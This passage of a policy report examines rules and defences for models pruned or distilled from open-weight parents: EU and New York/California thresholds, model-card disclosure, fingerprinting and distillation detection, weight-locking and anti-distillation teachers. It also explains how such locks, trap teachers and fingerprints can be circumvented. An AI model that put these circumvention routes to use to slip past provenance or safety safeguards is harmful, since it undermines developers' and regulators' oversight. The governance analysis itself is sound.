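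The threshold is even harder to reach for models derived from the largest parents. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. NVIDIA cut that model down to the 253B Ultra, and would have needed about 8 trillion tokens of ordinary training on the smaller model to use a third of that compute.

The European Commission justifies setting the threshold relative to the parent model on the grounds that a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. This justification depends on the modified model being as large as the original. If someone cuts a 405B model to 8B, each token of ordinary training takes about a fiftieth as much compute, but the threshold does not change.

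The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run, including distillation, as part of that model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick's note *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that the provider's later versions therefore never count as new models. On that reading, Mistral's three Ministral models belong to the lifecycle of Mistral Small 3.1. If a parent has systemic risk, its developer must keep assessing that risk as it makes smaller versions, but an outsider could make the same small model from the same weights and have no such duty.

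Outsiders who cross the threshold must document their modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data they used. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the parent has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

Releasing a model under a free and open-source licence removes the documentation and representative duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Apache 2.0, which Mistral used for Ministral 3, should qualify. Meta's Llama licences probably don't, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, and the Commission lists such limits as disqualifying.

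### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act originally had a clause on distillation. According to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, the law covered "frontier" models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Even that clause would not have covered most of the models described here. Assuming a rented H100 sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the 3.6 × 10²² operations used to make Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B would cost about $100,000. A derived model would need roughly 50 times as much computing to reach $5 million.

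The amended RAISE Act in New York no longer contains the distillation clause or the dollar threshold, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

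The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Pruning and retraining seem to be such modifications. If so, a small model pruned from a frontier parent would inherit the parent's count and so be a frontier model. A student trained from random weights to match a frontier teacher would not inherit the teacher's count, because the teacher's training was not the student's original run. Removing the distillation clause therefore matters more for such students than for pruned models.

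An outsider who prunes a downloaded model would probably still not be covered. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model in question, and the outsider performs only the operations needed for retraining. No court has tested this reading.

A developer that prunes its own frontier model has clearer duties. It must publish a transparency report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they have some say in that decision. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later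 ones.

None of the open-weight parents described earlier appears to reach 10²⁶ operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B, the largest, took a little over a third of that. The analysis is probably similar for California's SB 53, since Cooley says New York's new definition of a frontier model tracks California's.

### What licences and model cards disclose

Some licences require a derived model's maker to reveal its origin. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model built from Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name, which is why NVIDIA's models have names like Llama-3.1-Minitron. Apache 2.0 requires people to pass on the licence and existing notices, but they can choose any name. These terms help trace a model's origin only if its maker complies.

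Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, can be confusing even when they name the parent model. In its card for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, NVIDIA describes the model as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA" and, in the next paragraph, as compressed from a 9B model. NVIDIA may have copied the first phrase from an older card, or may mean that it trained the original ancestor itself.

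A researcher measuring the effects of derivation who believed the first statement could wrongly include the model in a baseline of from-scratch models. The card also lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training data. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If NVIDIA instead retrained the 4B model on about 110 billion tokens, as in its earlier Elastic run, with the 9B model as teacher, the total would be about 5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fiftieth as many.

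The version of the card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is more informative about other influences. NVIDIA lists about 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic web text generated with models from Alibaba and Mistral, and reasoning examples from DeepSeek, so a careful reader could work out much of the model's ancestry. The test results cover mathematics, coding, following instructions, using tools, hallucination and video games, but not refusals or hazardous knowledge, so the card gives little information about the model's safety.

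### Tracing a model without its maker's help

If a maker does not disclose a model's origin, an investigator can compare the model with possible parents. A shared vocabulary is one clue. For example, Llama-3.1-Minitron keeps its parent's 128,256 tokens. However, developers sometimes borrow another model's vocabulary without using its weights.

Comparing outputs is a stronger test. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, developed a method for an investigator who has the student's weights but can only send inputs to the possible teachers. It first generates inputs on which the student is confident, then runs them through the student and every candidate teacher. One of its two kinds of score is:

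```
score = average over inputs of  1 / (distance between the two outputs + a small constant)
```

The candidate with the highest score is the likely teacher. For image classifiers, the distance is the KL divergence that developers minimise during distillation, so a successful student should be easy to identify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Shi and colleagues trained four teachers and distilled each into four students for every distillation method they tested. Their detection method improved accuracy over the best competing method by 59.6% on CIFAR-10, 71.2% on the larger ImageNet collection, and 20.0% for models that generate images from text.

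These are gains over other methods, not the share of students it identified correctly, and none of the models was a language model. The basic version always names one of the candidates, so it gives a wrong answer if the real teacher is not among them. Shi and colleagues describe a version that handles this by requiring a minimum score.

Shared wrong answers can also help trace a language model's origin. Two models trained separately will often both answer correctly about a common fact, but they are less likely to make the same mistake about an obscure one. If a museum opened in 1934 and two models both answer 1921, they may share an ancestor. Li combines this evidence with a measure of how many rare facts two models have in common. He reports that the test distinguishes models that share weights, models that differ only in post-training and models retrained from scratch. The test needs only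 the models' answers, so it also works when their weights are private.

Pruning probably makes this fingerprint fainter, because it mostly removes rare facts. Suppose a parent knows 100 rare facts and its derived model keeps 25 of them. The two share only 25% of the rare facts that either knows, even though everything the smaller model knows came from its parent. Shared mistakes may survive pruning better, but distillation could also pass a teacher's wrong guesses to a student without any shared weights, and two unrelated models may have been trained on the same online error. The test could therefore suggest a connection between two models without showing which kind.

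Developers can also plant a fingerprint, such as a secret prompt that triggers a fixed reply. Li cites work that put 24,576 fingerprints into one model, and they survived fine-tuning. Pruning followed by 100 billion tokens of retraining is much harsher than fine-tuning, and ordinary retraining text would hardly ever contain the secret prompts.

### Locking the weights

A developer could instead try to make released weights hard to retrain. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proposes DLR-Lock, which exploits a difference in memory use between running a model and training it. A program that runs a model can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a program that trains it usually has to keep them in memory to work out how to adjust the parameters.

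DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block with a long chain of thin layers that has about the same number of parameters and computes nearly the same result. The number of layers is roughly:

```
layers = parameters in the block / (2 x channels x rank)
```

The rank is the width of the thin layers. A feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B has 176 million parameters and 4,096 channels, so at an illustrative rank of 256, more than 80 thin layers would replace it. Under simplifying assumptions, the computation needed for ordinary fine-tuning rises at least in proportion to the number of channels divided by the rank, which is 16 in this example.

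Sakamoto and colleagues tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and on models they had trained themselves. The locked models kept the originals' abilities and, with specially written software, ran at close to the original speed. Fine-tuning them took more memory, was less stable and slowed down disproportionately. Knowing how the lock worked didn't help much, since freezing some parameters, training only small add-on tables and converting the thin layers back into ordinary blocks all failed to make adaptation efficient.

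Nobody appears to have tested whether the lock stops pruning. It would make retraining the inherited layers take a lot of compute, but an outsider could still use the locked model as a teacher for a student with random starting weights, because the teacher only has to make predictions. The outsider would then lose the advantage of starting from the parent's weights, which was worth about 12 points in Tang and colleagues' comparison.

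Sakamoto and colleagues concede that no defence can stop someone who can afford to train or distil an equivalent model. One group could also pay to undo the lock and share the result, so that nobody else has to pay. Harmless users face the same extra cost as malicious ones.

### Defences that change a model's outputs

Another approach is to make the teacher's outputs misleading to students. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, fine-tuned teachers with a reward for solving tasks, staying close to the original model and moving away from a model that stood in for the student. These teachers still performed well on their tasks, but students trained to match them collapsed. Rewarding closeness to the stand-in instead made the teachers easier to learn from.

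A company that hosts a model on its own servers could use such a version, hide the logits or limit how many questions each customer asks. These measures don't restrict people who have already downloaded the weights, because they can run the model themselves and read every logit.

Releasing only the misleading version would put the defence in the weights, but an outsider might well remove it with a fine-tuning run like NVIDIA's teacher correction. An outsider could also ignore the teacher's outputs. Sheared-LLaMA was retrained without a teacher, so a misleading one would have made no difference.

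### Whose job is it?

The best argument for asking a parent model's developer to assess likely derived models is that only that developer can act before the parent's weights are public. Pruning and distillation are well documented, and outsiders who use them may have no legal duty to test the result. The developer usually also has more money, more experience with hazard tests and better knowledge of the training data.

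For a large parent, making a test model would take very little computing compared with training the parent. Retraining an 8B model on 100 billion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B as its teacher would take about 8.6 × 10²² operations, or 0.24% of the computing used to train the parent. The developer would also have to pay for post-training and expert testing, which may cost more than the retraining.

One argument against requiring the original developer to assess derived models is that there would be too many to test. Outsiders can choose different sizes, pruning methods and retraining texts, and no developer could try every combination. New methods also appear after release. NVIDIA published Nemotron Elastic 16 months after Meta released Llama 3.1, so Meta could not have included it in an assessment. Testing a few derived models could also reassure people about the many that nobody had tested.

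Responsibility arguably belongs to whoever derives the model, because they choose the retraining text and could add hazardous material that the parent never contained. They can also run a test such as WMDP on the finished model in hours. The amended RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that another party was responsible for a harm. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes terms that the governor set out when signing the original law. Under those terms, a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party modified may describe the limits of its own knowledge.

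The European Commission makes a similar argument for modifications above its one-third threshold, where it considers that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk". But pruning normally uses far less computing than the threshold, and its results are fairly predictable. Someone who modifies a model below the threshold doesn't take on a provider's duties, so the Commission's argument for shifting responsibility doesn't cover most derived models.

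A limited duty would answer much of the objection about cost. The developer of a parent model could make one or two small models with the best published recipe, measure their hazardous knowledge, and compare them with the best small models already available. This would show what an ordinary developer was likely to get, but not what someone could achieve by retraining on specialist hazardous text.
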